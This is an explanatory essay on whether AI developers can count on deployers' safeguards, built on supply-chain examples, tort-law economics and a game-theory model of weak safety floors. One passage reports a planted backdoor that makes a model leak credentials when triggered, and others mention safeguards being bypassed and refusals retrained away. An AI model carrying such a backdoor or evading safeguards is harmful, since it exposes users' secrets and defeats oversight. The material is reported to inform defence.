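# Whether AI developers can rely on deployers' safeguards when deciding how much to spend on safety

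## Who builds AI models, who deploys them, and what each can make safe

An AI developer trains a general-purpose model, which can write, summarise, program and answer questions on almost any subject, and supplies it to others. A deployer builds that model into a product or service for users, sometimes after training it further. Both can take precautions against harm. A developer relies on deployers' safeguards when it decides to take fewer precautions itself because it expects deployers to take some.

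A developer's reliance on a deployer's safeguards can be sensible, because paying for the same check twice may waste money and the deployer may be better able to carry it out. But a danger can go unaddressed when each company assumes the other has dealt with it.

### The chain from developer to user

Fast Company Middle East's *Should AI companies be able to outsource safety?*, an opinion article by a researcher who studies the problem, gives the example of a firm that makes software for summarising doctors' clinical notes. The firm adapts an existing model, such as GPT or Claude, to clinical work, so the large AI company is the developer and the software firm is the deployer. The doctors are the users. The patient has the most to lose from a bad summary but may never use the software. *Risk Mitigation Strategies for the Open Foundation Model Value Chain*, by Srikumar, Chmielinski and Chang,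 lists medical patients among the "AI subjects" who are outside the value chain.

Deployers often get access to a model through a cloud host, a company that runs the developer's model on its own servers and sells access to it. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) gives Amazon Bedrock and Microsoft Azure as examples.

Real supply chains are more complicated than this. *Allocating accountability in AI supply chains* (Brown, 2023) describes a company that sells hospitals a tool for spotting cancer in lung X-rays and buys another company's voice-recognition model to process the doctors' spoken comments. The notes firm could easily end up in the same position, with two developers supplying it and a hospital customer that has its own rules. One company can also have several roles. OpenAI, for example, trains GPT models and runs a store for applications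 built on them.

Williams and colleagues report that Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service grew from over 1,000 customer organisations in early 2023 to over 18,000 by the end of that year. A developer with that many deployers cannot know each of them, so it has to form expectations about deployers in general, or about a few types of them.

### What each party can add, and what each knows

Precautions come in two kinds. A model-level safeguard is part of the model itself: the developer leaves dangerous material out of the training data, say, or trains the model to refuse certain requests. A deployment safeguard sits around the model where people use it, and includes filters, usage rules, identity checks, human review and monitoring. For the notes tool the division looks roughly like this, going by the safeguards that Fast Company Middle East, Srikumar and colleagues and AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse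 detection* list (AWS is Amazon's cloud business):

| Party | What it can add | What it is well placed to know | What it may be unable to see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Screened training data, trained refusals, tests for misuse, documentation | How it trained the model and where its tests found weaknesses | The clinic, the doctors, and the changes each deployer makes |
| Cloud host | Automated abuse detection, suspension of accounts | Suspicious traffic on its own servers | Whether an alarming request is legitimate work |
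| Deployer | Clinical validation, filters fitted to the task, human review, error monitoring | Who the users are and what a good summary contains | Weaknesses that came with the model |
| User | A check of the summary against the patient, reports of errors | The patient | How either company tested the product |

Responsibilities overlap more than a table suggests. Srikumar and colleagues drew up 15 safeguards after a workshop that the Partnership on AI, a non-profit group, held with GitHub in April 2024. For several safeguards, they name a main actor and a secondary one. Testing a model for misuse, for instance, falls mainly to the developer, but also to firms that adapt the model or build applications on it. When responsibility is shared, one company can wait for the other to act. Srikumar and colleagues cite studies in which nobody took responsibility for this reason, and they add that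 poor documentation for deployers makes the problem worse.

Developers' own safeguards can fail, which gives them a practical reason to want other people's as well. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), an expert review led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, estimated that sophisticated attackers succeed around half the time if they have ten attempts. It also describes how developers respond with defence-in-depth, combining safeguards in training, deployment and later monitoring so that one failure does less damage.

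A deployer's knowledge of where requests come from can matter as much as the safeguards it installs. On its public-sector blog, AWS concedes that the safety mechanisms on its platform cannot tell malicious intent from legitimate need, and gives the example of a healthcare provider processing crisis-intervention notes. A note about an overdose has to name the drug and the dose. Blocking that text for every customer would ruin the notes tool, but allowing it for everyone would also allow it for people with malicious intent. The company deploying the notes tool can better judge what to allow because it knows that the request came from a hospital ward. This is probably the best argument for leaving some precautions to deployers, and it applies even if doing so saves the developer no money.

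The developer's knowledge is just as hard to replace. Williams and colleagues point out that deployers may have only partial knowledge of how the developer built the model, and limited access to it, so they can miss a risk or even weaken a safeguard without noticing. Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* (2026) describes an experiment that shows how little ordinary testing may reveal. The security company ProjectDiscovery planted a backdoor, a hidden behaviour activated by a trigger, in a small model from Alibaba. When the trigger appeared, the model handed over a software project's credentials. The researchers thought that almost nothing a typical company runs would detect the backdoor. This flaw was deliberate, and most inherited weaknesses will be less dramatic, but the notes firm faces a similar difficulty, because clinical validation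 finds errors that appear in the test notes and a rare error may not be among them.

Developers and deployers therefore need to share information with each other. Brown argues that deployers need to know how the developer built and tested the system, and need a way to report problems to whoever can fix them. He also warns that some firms, perhaps small ones, will lack the power, access or capability to deal with every risk in what they sell. A developer can't rely on such a firm to handle all of those risks, even if the firm is willing.

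### Hosted and open-weight models

A developer's control over a model after supplying it depends on how it is supplied. A hosted model runs on servers that the developer or a cloud company controls. The notes firm sends each note over the internet and gets a summary back, and whoever runs the servers can monitor that traffic, block a request or close the firm's account. An open-weight model is a file of parameters, the numbers a model learns during training, that anyone can download, run and alter. The developer cannot monitor its use or take it back.

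The developer of a hosted model can switch it off for everyone but cannot always tell who is using it. On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend all foreign nationals' access to two new models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 (Anthropic, *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, 2026). Anthropic disabled both models for all its customers because, according to Fast Company Middle East, it could not verify users' nationality in real time. A deployer with a few hundred doctors under contract would have had a much better chance of finding out its users' nationalities.

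When a cloud host sits between the developer and the deployer, the developer may see nothing of how its model is used. On Bedrock, AWS normally copies the developer's software into accounts that the developer cannot enter, and the developer cannot see logs, customers' prompts or the model's answers. InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* (2026) reported an exception in June. Customers who wanted Fable 5 or Mythos 5 had to let Anthropic receive their prompts and outputs and keep them for 30 days, with human review. According to a later AWS page, which also covers Fable 5.1, AWS instead stores all the traffic itself for up to 30 days, may have its own staff review what the automated systems flag, and shares none of it with the developer, though terms may vary by region. Knowing that a model is hosted therefore tells us little about how much its developer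 can observe.

Anthropic's *Covered Models*, a list of its most capable models and the rules for them, explains that the company keeps data because some misuse becomes visible only across many requests. A filter that looks at one prompt at a time would miss it. Customers with strict duties of confidentiality found the policy hard to accept, and Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* sets out a compromise that the company plans to roll out from autumn 2026. Under it, automated systems scan a rolling window of traffic for signs of serious misuse. The customer can keep the stored data in its own cloud account. Flags go to the customer's staff, and no Anthropic employee has to look at them.

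If the notes firm joined this scheme, the deployer would judge the flags that the developer raises. Anthropic designed the system expecting somebody at the firm to read them, so it would be relying on the firm to do so. A flag that nobody reads does little good. Anthropic still applies its usage policy, real-time filters and enforcement, even to customers it temporarily exempts from data retention, and it can withdraw the exemption.

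A developer that releases a model's weights loses most of these levers, and people who otherwise disagree about open weights accept this. *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter from Microsoft whose other signatories include Amazon, Meta, NVIDIA and OpenAI, supports open-weight models but concedes that developers can't control weights once they are released and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, disputed parts of the letter in a reply the same month, but he also wrote that guardrails are very difficult to apply to these models, that their use is very difficult to monitor, and that nobody can withdraw the weights. The signatories expect a wide community of researchers to find weaknesses and build safeguards, whereas Amodei thinks it at least as likely that openness makes safeguards harder to develop.

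An open-weight model lets the notes firm keep patient data on its own machines, and no order to a developer can switch the firm's product off overnight. But the firm takes on work that a developer or host would otherwise do. According to Help Net Security's summary of guidance from Microsoft and NVIDIA, that work includes filtering inputs, moderating outputs, restricting access, limiting the rate of requests and maintaining human oversight. The guidance also tells firms to check a cryptographic signature, which confirms that the file they received is the one the developer published.

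If the firm does all of this well, its patients are safer, but its precautions do nothing about a stranger who downloads the same file and runs it at home. The important measure for the developer is coverage, the share of harmful attempts that pass through a deployer with working safeguards. Someone who wants to misuse an open-weight model can be his own deployer, run it without filters, and retrain it to remove its refusals. With a hosted model, he at least has to get past whoever runs the servers. Talking about "deployers" as a group can obscure this difference, because the careful ones and the dangerous ones may be different people.

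Some developers openly take other people's precautions into account when they release weights. Thinking Machines Lab's *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026) considers both whether a model is safe and whether the ecosystem around it is ready. The company, which has released two open-weight models, tries to improve that readiness through staged releases and support for defenders. It also acknowledges that release is irreversible. A developer that misjudges the deployers of a hosted model can tighten its own safeguards later, but with open weights it has to be right on the day of release about everyone who will ever download them.

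### Predicting that deployers will act, and being entitled to expect it

Suppose the notes firm promises the developer that a clinician will check a sample of summaries every week, so the developer tests its model less on medical text. Whether that is acceptable depends on three further questions.

- By what standard should the developer's precautions be judged? One could assess the model alone, as if no deployer added anything, or assess the finished product with the clinician's check included.
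- What does reliance do to spending on both sides? The developer might cut back by less than the firm adds, or by more. The firm might also do less once it sees that the developer has tested thoroughly.
- When is the expectation behind reliance faulty? The clinician may never do the checks, or may do them and miss exactly the errors that the model makes. Or the harm may come through a different deployer that has no clinician.

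A developer can "expect" a deployer's check in two senses. It can predict that the firm will do the check, or it can expect the check as a teacher expects homework, meaning that the firm ought to do it and the developer is entitled to proceed as if it will. Either can be true without the other. If the contract requires weekly checks but the developer knows that most customers skip them, the developer is entitled to the checks but can't reasonably predict that they will happen. If a hospital group reviews every summary out of caution, though nobody obliges it to, the developer can predict the review but has no claim to it.

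On its Bedrock page, AWS tells customers that they are responsible for what they and their users put into a model and for what comes out. That statement may matter a good deal in a dispute over who should pay, but it isn't evidence that any customer checks anything. The amount of harm to patients depends on whether the developer is right about which checks customers will carry out, while blame and compensation may depend on whether the developer was entitled to rely on those checks.

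Evidence tends to bear on either what deployers will do or what developers are entitled to expect of them. Surveys and measurements of deployers' behaviour test the first directly, provided the sample resembles the developer's customers. Experiments can show whether a safeguard works under attack, or whether people grow careless when they know someone else will check, but only under the conditions of the test. Statutes, court rulings and contracts bear on what developers are entitled to expect. Developers' policies record what they ask of deployers and what they undertake to do themselves, but not whether deployers comply.

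Economic reasoning can identify the cheapest way to split precautions if one already knows what each costs and how each party behaves. Reliability theory, the mathematics of how systems fail, gives the residual risk, which is the expected harm left after all the safeguards are applied, but this requires knowing how often each safeguard fails and whether they fail together. Game theory models how the parties behave. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) models a developer and a deployer that each respond to the other's choices and to a regulator's rules. Such a model can establish that a harmful response is possible and under what assumptions it occurs. It does not measure how large the response is at any actual company, and the Fast Company Middle East article says that the model is not a measure of any existing law.

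Reported cases can prove that a kind of failure happens, and often show how, but they are poor evidence of how frequently it happens. In 2025, Williams and colleagues looked for verifiable examples of concrete harm from firms that had modified someone else's model, and found surprisingly few. They thought one possible reason was that it is hard to prove the modification caused the harm. A short list of cases is therefore weak reassurance for a developer deciding how much safety work to leave to others.

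## Economic reasoning on when to count another party's precautions

### The Hand formula

Economists judge a precaution by comparing its cost with the harm it prevents. American negligence law, which makes people pay for harm they cause through carelessness, has a well-known version of this test. It comes from *United States v. Carroll Towing Co* (1947), in which a federal appeals court, the Second Circuit, ruled on a barge that sank in New York harbour in January 1944. The court also considered how far one party may count on another's care.

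The barge, the *Anna C*, lay at a Manhattan pier with a cargo of flour. A tug's deckhand and a harbourmaster carelessly readjusted its mooring lines, and it broke loose and drifted into a tanker. The tanker's propeller made a hole in the barge, which sank. Two tugs nearby had pumps that could have kept it afloat, but nobody was on board the barge to notice the leak. Its attendant had left 21 hours before it broke loose, and the court had to decide whether the barge's owner was at fault for his absence.

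Judge Learned Hand wrote that a barge owner's duty depends on the probability that the barge will break away (P), the gravity of the resulting injury (L) and the burden of adequate precautions (B). An owner who omits a precaution is liable if B is less than P times L. A 1% chance of losing $10,000, for example, is an expected loss of $100, so a sensible owner would pay $50 to remove the risk but not $150.

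Hand included other people's carelessness in the probability. Workers in the crowded wartime harbour were constantly moving barges, and he thought it reasonable to expect that some would do it badly in their haste. The owner should therefore have had somebody on board during working hours. But Hand did not blame the owner for the barge breaking loose, because the deckhand and the harbourmaster would have ignored an attendant's protests. An attendant could only have called for help afterwards. The owner had to bear a third of the sinking damage and none of the collision damage.

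So a precaution gets credit only for the harm it would have prevented, given what other people were likely to do. The same reasoning applies to a developer. Let H be the expected yearly harm with no safeguards, s the share of it that deployers stop, e the share of the remaining harm that a model-level safeguard would prevent, and C the yearly cost of that safeguard. The safeguard is worth buying if

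e × (1 − s) × H > C

The more harm deployers stop, the less is left for the developer's measure to prevent. Here, s must be the share of harm that deployers actually stop, regardless of what their contracts require.

### When one precaution is enough and when both are needed

*Shared Liability and Excessive Care*, by Guttel, Procaccia and Winter, gives the example of two factories beside a lake. Each can install a filter for 6, and contamination of the lake would cost 10. If the lake is contaminated only when both factories discharge waste, one filter is enough to protect it, which economists call alternative care. If waste from one factory is enough to contaminate the lake, both factories need filters, which is called joint care.

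With alternative care, only one factory should install a filter, because a filter costs 6 and prevents damage of 10, while a second would waste another 6. *Joint and Multiple Tortfeasors* (Landes and Posner, 1980) concludes more generally that only the party that can avoid the harm at lower cost should take care, according to Dillbary's summary in the *University of Chicago Law Review*. A court can achieve this by holding both parties liable at first and then shifting the whole loss to the party with the lower cost of avoidance. If the factories split the damage instead, neither installs a filter, because each expects to pay 5, which is less than the filter's price.

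A refusal trained into a model and a deployer's filter come close to alternative care when either could block the same dangerous request. Neither works every time, so the second still catches some requests that the first misses, but fewer than it would catch alone. Anthropic's monitoring scheme for enterprise customers involves joint care, because its automated flags are useless unless the customer's staff read them, and the staff have nothing to read without the flags. A developer that expects deployers to be careful therefore has less reason to duplicate their filters but more reason to send them good flags and documentation.

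The Hand formula can also fail when care is joint. Suppose that raising flags costs 3, reading them costs 3, and only the two together prevent a harm of 10. Both companies should act. If neither does, each can argue that its precaution alone would have achieved nothing, and a court that tests them one at a time may excuse both. *Causation and the Incentives of Multiple Injurers* finds a related weakness in the legal rule that a careless party pays only for the additional harm its carelessness caused. With two or more injurers, this rule can keep them in a wasteful outcome because neither gains by changing its behavior unless the other does too.

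Guttel and colleagues conclude that liability shared between several parties can produce too much care as well as too little. In the joint-care version of the lake example, two filters cost 12 in total and prevent a harm of 10, so neither factory should buy one. But once one factory has a filter, the other buys one too, because it would pay 6 for the filter and 10 for the damage.

Many cases fall between these extremes. In an example from Visscher's *The Legal Duty to Incorporate Mistakes of the Victim* (2008), an accident costs 100 and has a 15% chance of happening if nobody takes care. The chance falls to 12% if only the victim takes care, 10% if only the injurer does and 6% if both do. Care costs the injurer 3 and the victim 2. The expected loss plus the cost of care is therefore 15 if nobody takes care, 14 if only the victim does, 13 if only the injurer does and 11 if both do. Both should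 take care because that gives the lowest total, even though either precaution helps alone.

### Acting first and acting second

A developer trains its model before deployers choose their filters. This order matters because the second party can respond to what the first has done, and the first can foresee that response. Shavell (1983), in *Torts in Which Victim and Injurer Act Sequentially*, found that liability rules lead both parties to behave optimally if, under those rules, the second party behaves optimally when the first has done so and not otherwise. He also found that this result may not hold in an extended version of his model.

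The difficulty is clearest when the first party has already made a mistake. In a case that Visscher takes from the economist Donald Wittman, a driver negligently left his truck on a highway and another driver ran into it. The court held the second driver liable because he had the last clear chance to avoid the collision. This rule makes sense once the truck is on the road, since swerving is easy. But if later drivers always have to pay, people have less reason to avoid leaving their trucks on the highway.

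Wittman's solution, as Visscher describes it, is to charge the careless first party for the second party's extra care and for any losses that still occur. If the second party fails to take that extra care, it pays for the losses. By this logic, a developer that released a poorly protected model would pay for the additional filters its deployers needed, and a deployer that skipped them would pay for the harm. Visscher doubts that courts could apply the scheme through negligence law alone, because a negligence claim requires a loss, which the extra care often prevents.

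Usually, though, a developer has to choose its precautions before it knows whether deployers will be careful. Visscher analyses the similar position of a manufacturer whose customers may misuse the product. If the law requires the manufacturer to make up for their carelessness, customers take too little care whatever the manufacturer does. The manufacturer then takes more care than would otherwise be efficient, and the total cost of accidents and precautions rises. Visscher suggests dividing the loss according to fault, so that both sides still have a reason to be careful. He makes an exception for people who would find care very expensive, since their low level of care may be efficient and the stronger party should then do more. A two-person start-up that builds on a large developer's model may well be in that position.

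Economists and lawyers have disagreed about whether a sensible person may assume that others are careful. Cirace (1992), in *A Theory of Negligence and Products Liability*, quotes the judge and economist Richard Posner, who held that people need not take extra care because others are careless. Cirace contrasts this with a 1938 Minnesota ruling that relying on another's care is not due care when doing so is obviously dangerous. He argues that Posner's view follows from the standard economic model's assumptions that everyone acts at the same time and knows for certain what the law requires and what care costs. Cirace sides with the lawyers when the first party to act can foresee that the second may be careless. A developer releasing a model is clearly in that situation, so it is not enough to say that deployers should have installed filters.

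The law is unsettled on this point. In *Tort Law's Temporality Impasse*, Abraham and White (2025) count at least half a dozen doctrines on wrongs committed one after another and find them inconsistent.

### Free riding

Even when everyone knows which precautions are worth taking, each company may hope that another will pay for them. In Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* (2004), the economist Hal Varian distinguishes three ways in which safety can depend on several people's work, using the walls of a city as an illustration:

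- **Total effort.** The strength of a single wall depends on the sum of all the builders' work.
- **Weakest link.** The wall has varying heights, and the lowest point decides whether attackers get over.
- **Best effort.** There are several walls, and only the highest matters.

In Varian's model, each party weighs only its own benefit and cost. When total effort matters, the party with the highest ratio of benefit to cost does all the work and the others free ride. The result is less safe than if they maximised their joint benefit. The wrong party may also be doing the work, since the one with the most to gain may not be able to do it most cheaply. The same is true in the best-effort case.

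Suppose that, acting alone, a developer would supply ten units of effort and a deployer would supply six. If they choose at the same time, the developer supplies ten and the deployer nothing. But if the developer chooses first, it can supply nothing and leave the deployer to supply six. It will do so if it values the money it saves more than the four lost units of safety. Varian proves that taking turns never makes the system safer in this case and can make it less safe. To get the most safety when parties take turns, the one with the lower ratio of benefit to cost should go first. An AI developer goes first whatever its ratio, so the order is wrong whenever its ratio is higher than its deployers'.

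In the weakest-link case, the party with the lowest ratio of benefit to cost sets the level of safety, because extra effort by anyone else is wasted. If parties differ in their costs, adding more of them makes the system less reliable. Safety doesn't fall when one party chooses before the other, since the first can choose the highest level the other is willing to match.

Who should be liable also depends on which of these cases applies. Varian shows that when total effort matters, it works to put all the liability on the party that can avoid the harm at the lowest cost, but he cites Shavell's warning that this rule is correct only in rather special circumstances. The rule generally does not work in the weakest-link case, where a court has to set a level of due care and make any party that falls short pay. A law that made either the developer or the deployer liable for everything would therefore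 suit a duplicated filter much better than the scheme of flags and readers.

Free riding can even make an extra safeguard counterproductive. Cheng (2005), in *Redundancy and Reliability*, gives the example of two employees assigned to a task that either could complete alone, and shows that adding such backup can make a system less reliable. All of these results come from models, and they don't show how strongly AI companies respond to each other's spending.

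A developer's safeguards and a deployer's filter may be close to alternative care for any single request. Across deployers, though, the situation can resemble a weakest-link problem. A person who wants help with a cyberattack needs only one deployer that will provide it, so good filters at the others do little to stop him.

### A worked example

Suppose a model with no safeguards would cause an expected $10m of harm a year. A model-level measure costs $3m a year and prevents 80% of the harm that other safeguards don't stop. If deployers have no safeguards, the measure prevents $8m of harm a year and is worth buying. If deployers stop a share s of the harm, it prevents $8m × (1 − s), so it is worth buying only if s is below 62.5%.

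Suppose deployers' filters stop 95% of the harmful attempts that reach them, and every attempt is equally harmful. The share of harm stopped is then 95% multiplied by coverage, which is the share of attempts that meet a working filter. The table compares coverage of 80% with coverage of 30%.

| | 80% coverage | 30% coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Share of harm that deployers stop | 76% | 28.5% |
| Harm left after their filters | $2.40m | $7.15m |
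| Harm the model-level measure would prevent | $1.92m | $5.72m |
| Cost of the measure | $3.00m | $3.00m |
| Net gain from buying it | −$1.08m | $2.72m |

At 80% coverage, the developer is right to rely on its deployers, since the measure would cost more than it saves. But if harmful users notice which deployers have filters and move to those that don't, and coverage falls to 30%, the measure is worth nearly twice its price, even though both it and the filters work as well as before.

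The developer should buy the measure once coverage falls below about 66%, well before it reaches 30%. Coverage falls to that point when about 18% of the attempts that used to meet a filter have moved elsewhere, which is not a large margin when people are actively looking for a way round the filters.

This makes average coverage the wrong number to use when users choose their deployer. A developer might find that working filters cover 80% of its customers or traffic. But most traffic is harmless, and people attempting harm have a reason to move to the other 20%. The developer needs to know what share of harmful attempts the filters cover after those people have reacted to them. The average is less misleading for accidents. A doctor doesn't choose a tool for summarising notes because it lacks error checks, so the share of summaries that somebody checks may be a fair estimate of the share of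 errors that are covered, although careless clinics could still produce more than their share of errors.

The example also takes the deployers' filters as given and ignores their cost. This is right for a developer whose deployers will install them anyway, but it does not settle who ought to take precautions. The model-level measure alone costs $3m and leaves $2m of harm, a total of $5m. Filters alone, at 80% coverage, leave $2.4m of harm, so they are cheaper only if they cost all deployers together less than $2.6m. Divided among 18,000 deployers, roughly the number of customer organisations that Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service had at the end of 2023, this is about $144 each. If the filters cost more than that, a developer that relies on them instead of the model-level measure saves itself $3m but raises the combined cost of harm and precautions.

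The estimate that the measure prevents 80% of the remaining harm also assumes that it works as well on attempts that get past a filter as on any others. But people who can get past a filter may also be good at getting past a trained refusal.

### The case for reliance

The best argument for leaving precautions to others is that a model often lacks the information to distinguish a harmful request from a harmless one. *AI safety is not a model property* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2024) gives the example of phishing, in which a fraudulent email leads its reader to a malicious page or attachment. The email looks like any other, and the model has no access to the page. To be sure that a model never writes phishing emails, a developer would have to make it refuse to write any emails, including legitimate marketing emails. Disinformation raises the same problem, since a propagandist can ask for accurate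 summaries of news stories and add the misleading context himself.

Under Narayanan and Kapoor's argument, the burden, B, in the Hand formula is higher, because the cost of a trained refusal includes the value of the legitimate requests it blocks for every customer. If the measure in the worked example also cost legitimate users $3m a year, its full cost would be $6m, and it would not be worth buying even at 30% coverage. A deployer can block more selectively if it knows its users.

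The argument supports reliance on deployers less than it first appears to, because many of the defences that Narayanan and Kapoor recommend belong to neither the developer nor the deployer. Email companies run the scanners that catch phishing, and social networks label bot accounts. A deployer that offers an email-writing tool may be as unable as the model to see the malicious page that a phishing email links to. Narayanan and Kapoor do want whoever hosts a model to monitor it for misuse, because an analyst reviewing hundreds of requests from one account has far more evidence than a model judging a single request. They also concede that defences outside the model place a great burden on the rest of society.

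They allow some exceptions. Child sexual abuse material is harmful whatever anyone does with it, so models should refuse to produce it. A model can't know whether the person in an intimate image consented, but they think refusing to generate any nudes is a worthwhile trade-off, whereas refusing to write any email is not. Cullen (2024), in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, replied that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the system around it, and that blanket statements ruling out either are unhelpful. By allowing exceptions, they had already conceded much of this. In each exception, the burden of refusing everyone is small compared with the harm, which is the comparison Hand made.

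Narayanan and Kapoor were less worried about biological weapons, because the information was already online and the hard steps were getting materials, growing cultures and spreading the result. That judgement was about the models of early 2024, and it becomes weaker as models get better at helping with those steps. They themselves wanted testers to warn early of models that could automate a complex cyberattack.

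### The case against reliance

Reliance is hardest to defend in cases of misuse, because the harm tends to occur wherever safeguards are worst. Developers can't easily call serious misuse a surprise, since many experts, and many of the companies themselves, have warned of it, as van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung point out in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (2024). They think it plausible that a developer would be liable if it released a model without reasonably effective safeguards and somebody used it to build a destructive computer worm, though they expect the law to differ between American states.

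Choi (2024), in *Negligence Liability for AI Developers*, explains that following industry standards does not satisfy the ordinary test of reasonable care if the entire industry takes too few precautions. A developer could therefore be negligent in leaving precautions to deployers even if the whole industry does so. Choi thinks a developer has a better excuse when someone else has retrained the model and it now behaves very differently. That excuse seems weaker if the model is open-weight and the developer knew that people would retrain it to remove its refusals.

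Liability may also fail to make deployers careful. A company cannot pay more in damages than it has, so the threat of a lawsuit gives it too little reason to prevent the largest harms, as van der Merwe and colleagues note. They make this point about developers, but it applies more strongly to small deployers. A deployer with $1m has no more financial reason to prevent a $100m harm than a $1m harm.

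Defenders of reliance can cite Visscher's result that deployers will do less if developers always make up for their carelessness. This is a real problem, but it is mainly an argument for keeping deployers liable for their share of the harm, and it does not show that a developer should leave out a cheap measure that would prevent a lot of damage. Defenders can also argue that model-level safeguards burden harmless users, but some safeguards do this more than others. A firm that summarises doctors' notes would suffer if its model could not discuss overdoses, but it would lose very little if the model lacked information about building a biological weapon.

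The measure can be worth buying even if the developer is not sure that harmful users will move. In the worked example, with no added burden on legitimate users, the measure loses $1.08m if coverage stays at 80% and gains $2.72m if it falls to 30%. If those are the only two possibilities, buying the measure has a positive expected value when the developer thinks the chance of the fall is above about 28%.

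## Game-theory models of safety spending by model makers and the firms that build on them

The worked example in the previous section held the deployers' filters fixed. Real deployers may spend less on safety when the developer spends more, and a developer may cut back if a law makes deployers spend more. Two game-theory models of AI supply chains include these reactions, but their results differ on whether a safety rule for deployers can make the finished product less safe.

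### A developer and a deployer that share revenue

Laufer and colleagues built the earlier model and set out its mathematics in a June 2025 version of their paper. The *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* published the paper on 20 July 2026, according to *Weak AI Regulation Is Worse Than No Regulation, Researchers Claim* (Yildirim, 2026), an article on the technology site Gizmodo.

The game has four steps. A regulator announces a minimum safety level, or floor, for one or both companies. The developer decides how much to invest in the model's safety and performance. The deployer sees the result and decides how much to add. Finally, the product earns revenue, and the companies divide it in a proportion they already know. Either company can stay out, in which case both earn nothing. The deployer's floor applies to the finished product, so the developer's contribution counts towards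 it.

The mechanism is easiest to follow with performance left out. Let x be the developer's investment in safety and y the safety of the finished product. Each unit of safety brings in revenue r, of which the developer gets a share δ. The payoffs are then

developer: δry − c₀x²

deployer: (1 − δ)ry − c₁(y − x)²

where c₀ and c₁ set how expensive safety is for each company. Because of the squares, doubling an investment quadruples its cost. Revenue rises with safety because customers pay more for a safer product, and without a rule this is the only reason either company invests. Each continues until a little more safety would cost as much as it brings in. The developer therefore invests δr/2c₀, and the deployer adds (1 − δ)r/2c₁.

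Suppose that r, c₀ and c₁ all equal 1 and the companies split revenue equally. Each then invests 0.25, final safety is 0.50, and each has a payoff of 0.1875. (The units are arbitrary, and 0.50 does not mean that the product prevents half of all harm.)

Without a rule, the deployer in this model adds 0.25 however much the developer has invested, so there is no crowding out. If the developer cut its investment by 0.1, the deployer would not fill the gap, and the product would be 0.1 less safe.

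### How a weak floor backfires

Now suppose that a law requires the finished product to reach a safety level of 0.49, slightly below the 0.50 it already reaches, and makes only the deployer responsible. The developer can then invest nothing, because the deployer has to supply the full 0.49 or leave the market. The deployer stays, because its half of the revenue is 0.245 and its costs are 0.2401, which leaves a payoff of 0.0049. The developer collects 0.245 and has no costs. The deployer has added 0.24 to its investment and the developer has withdrawn 0.25, so the product is slightly less safe than it was without the law. Laufer and colleagues call this backfiring.

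The table compares this rule with some others, still with an equal split of revenue and with performance left out.

| Rule | Developer invests | Deployer adds | Final safety | Developer's payoff | Deployer's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.1875 | 0.1875 |
| Deployer must reach 0.49 | 0 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.0049 |
| Deployer must reach 1 | 0.29 | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.414 | 0 |
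| Developer must reach 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.125 | 0.3125 |
| Developer must reach 0.5 and deployer 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Fast Company Middle East gives the analogy of a law that requires restaurants to inspect every ingredient but requires nothing of their suppliers. The suppliers can relax their own checks because they know the restaurants must do a final inspection.

A small cut in the developer's investment shows why the effect isn't peculiar to these numbers. Cutting it from 0.25 to 0.23 saves the developer 0.0096. Without a rule, final safety would fall by 0.02 and the developer would lose 0.01 in revenue, so the cut would be unprofitable. With a floor of 0.49, the deployer has to make up half of the cut. Final safety then falls by only 0.01 and the developer loses 0.005, so the cut is profitable. In this example, cutting the investment to zero is even more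 profitable.

The same reasoning applies whenever both companies get some of the revenue and the floor is just below the safety level they would have reached without it. Laufer and colleagues proved the result for products with both safety and performance, provided that costs are quadratic and each company would invest in both without a rule. The result holds whether safety work makes performance cheaper, leaves its cost unchanged or makes it somewhat more expensive. If safety work makes performance so expensive that the companies would invest nothing in safety without a rule, a floor cannot backfire because it cannot reduce safety any further.

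Their theorem guarantees that some weak floors reduce safety, but many others have no effect. In the example, the developer gains from investing nothing only if the floor is above 0.375, so a lower floor changes neither company's behavior. The harm is greatest just above that threshold. A floor of 0.38 lowers safety from 0.50 to 0.38, or by almost a quarter. A floor of exactly 0.50 leaves safety unchanged, but the deployer bears the entire cost and makes no profit. A regulator that set the floor slightly below current practice, to allow for error, would therefore reduce safety.

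Gizmodo's headline is therefore broader than the theorem. In this model, a floor on the developer alone never backfires, and a deployer's floor set above the existing level of safety increases safety, provided that both companies stay in business. (In the example, they leave if the deployer's floor is above 2.) But a token floor for the developer doesn't stop a weak floor for the deployer from backfiring. With the deployer's floor at 0.49, the backfiring stops only when the developer's floor reaches about 0.24, nearly what the developer would have invested voluntarily.

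### Renegotiating the revenue share

In simulations by Laufer and colleagues, some floors still backfired when the companies agreed on how to share the revenue after learning the rule but before investing. This timing let the deployer, which does badly under the weak floor, seek a larger share. The 49,686 simulated games combined different floors with 98 possible shares. The result held whether the companies chose the share to maximise the sum of their payoffs, the product of their payoffs or the smaller of the two.

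In the safety-only example with a floor of 0.49, the deal with the highest total payoff raises the developer's share to 87.75%. The developer then has to invest 0.245, because the deployer would otherwise make a loss and leave. The developer's payoff rises from the original 0.1875 to 0.37, but most of that increase comes from its larger share, so the increase overstates what the floor itself is worth to the developer. The deployer earns nothing, so it seems to have little reason to sign such a deal without a separate payment.

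If the companies instead aim for equal payoffs, the developer's share falls to 25.5%. The developer then invests nothing in safety, and the deployer supplies the full 0.49. Each company earns about 0.125, a third less than without the rule. Final safety is 0.49 under either deal, so renegotiation changes who pays for safety but doesn't restore the safety lost under the rule.

### Regulation as a commitment device

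The last row of the table shows the best outcome for the two companies together. Each invests 0.50, safety doubles to 1, and both payoffs rise from 0.1875 to 0.25. The companies need a law to reach this outcome, even though both prefer it.

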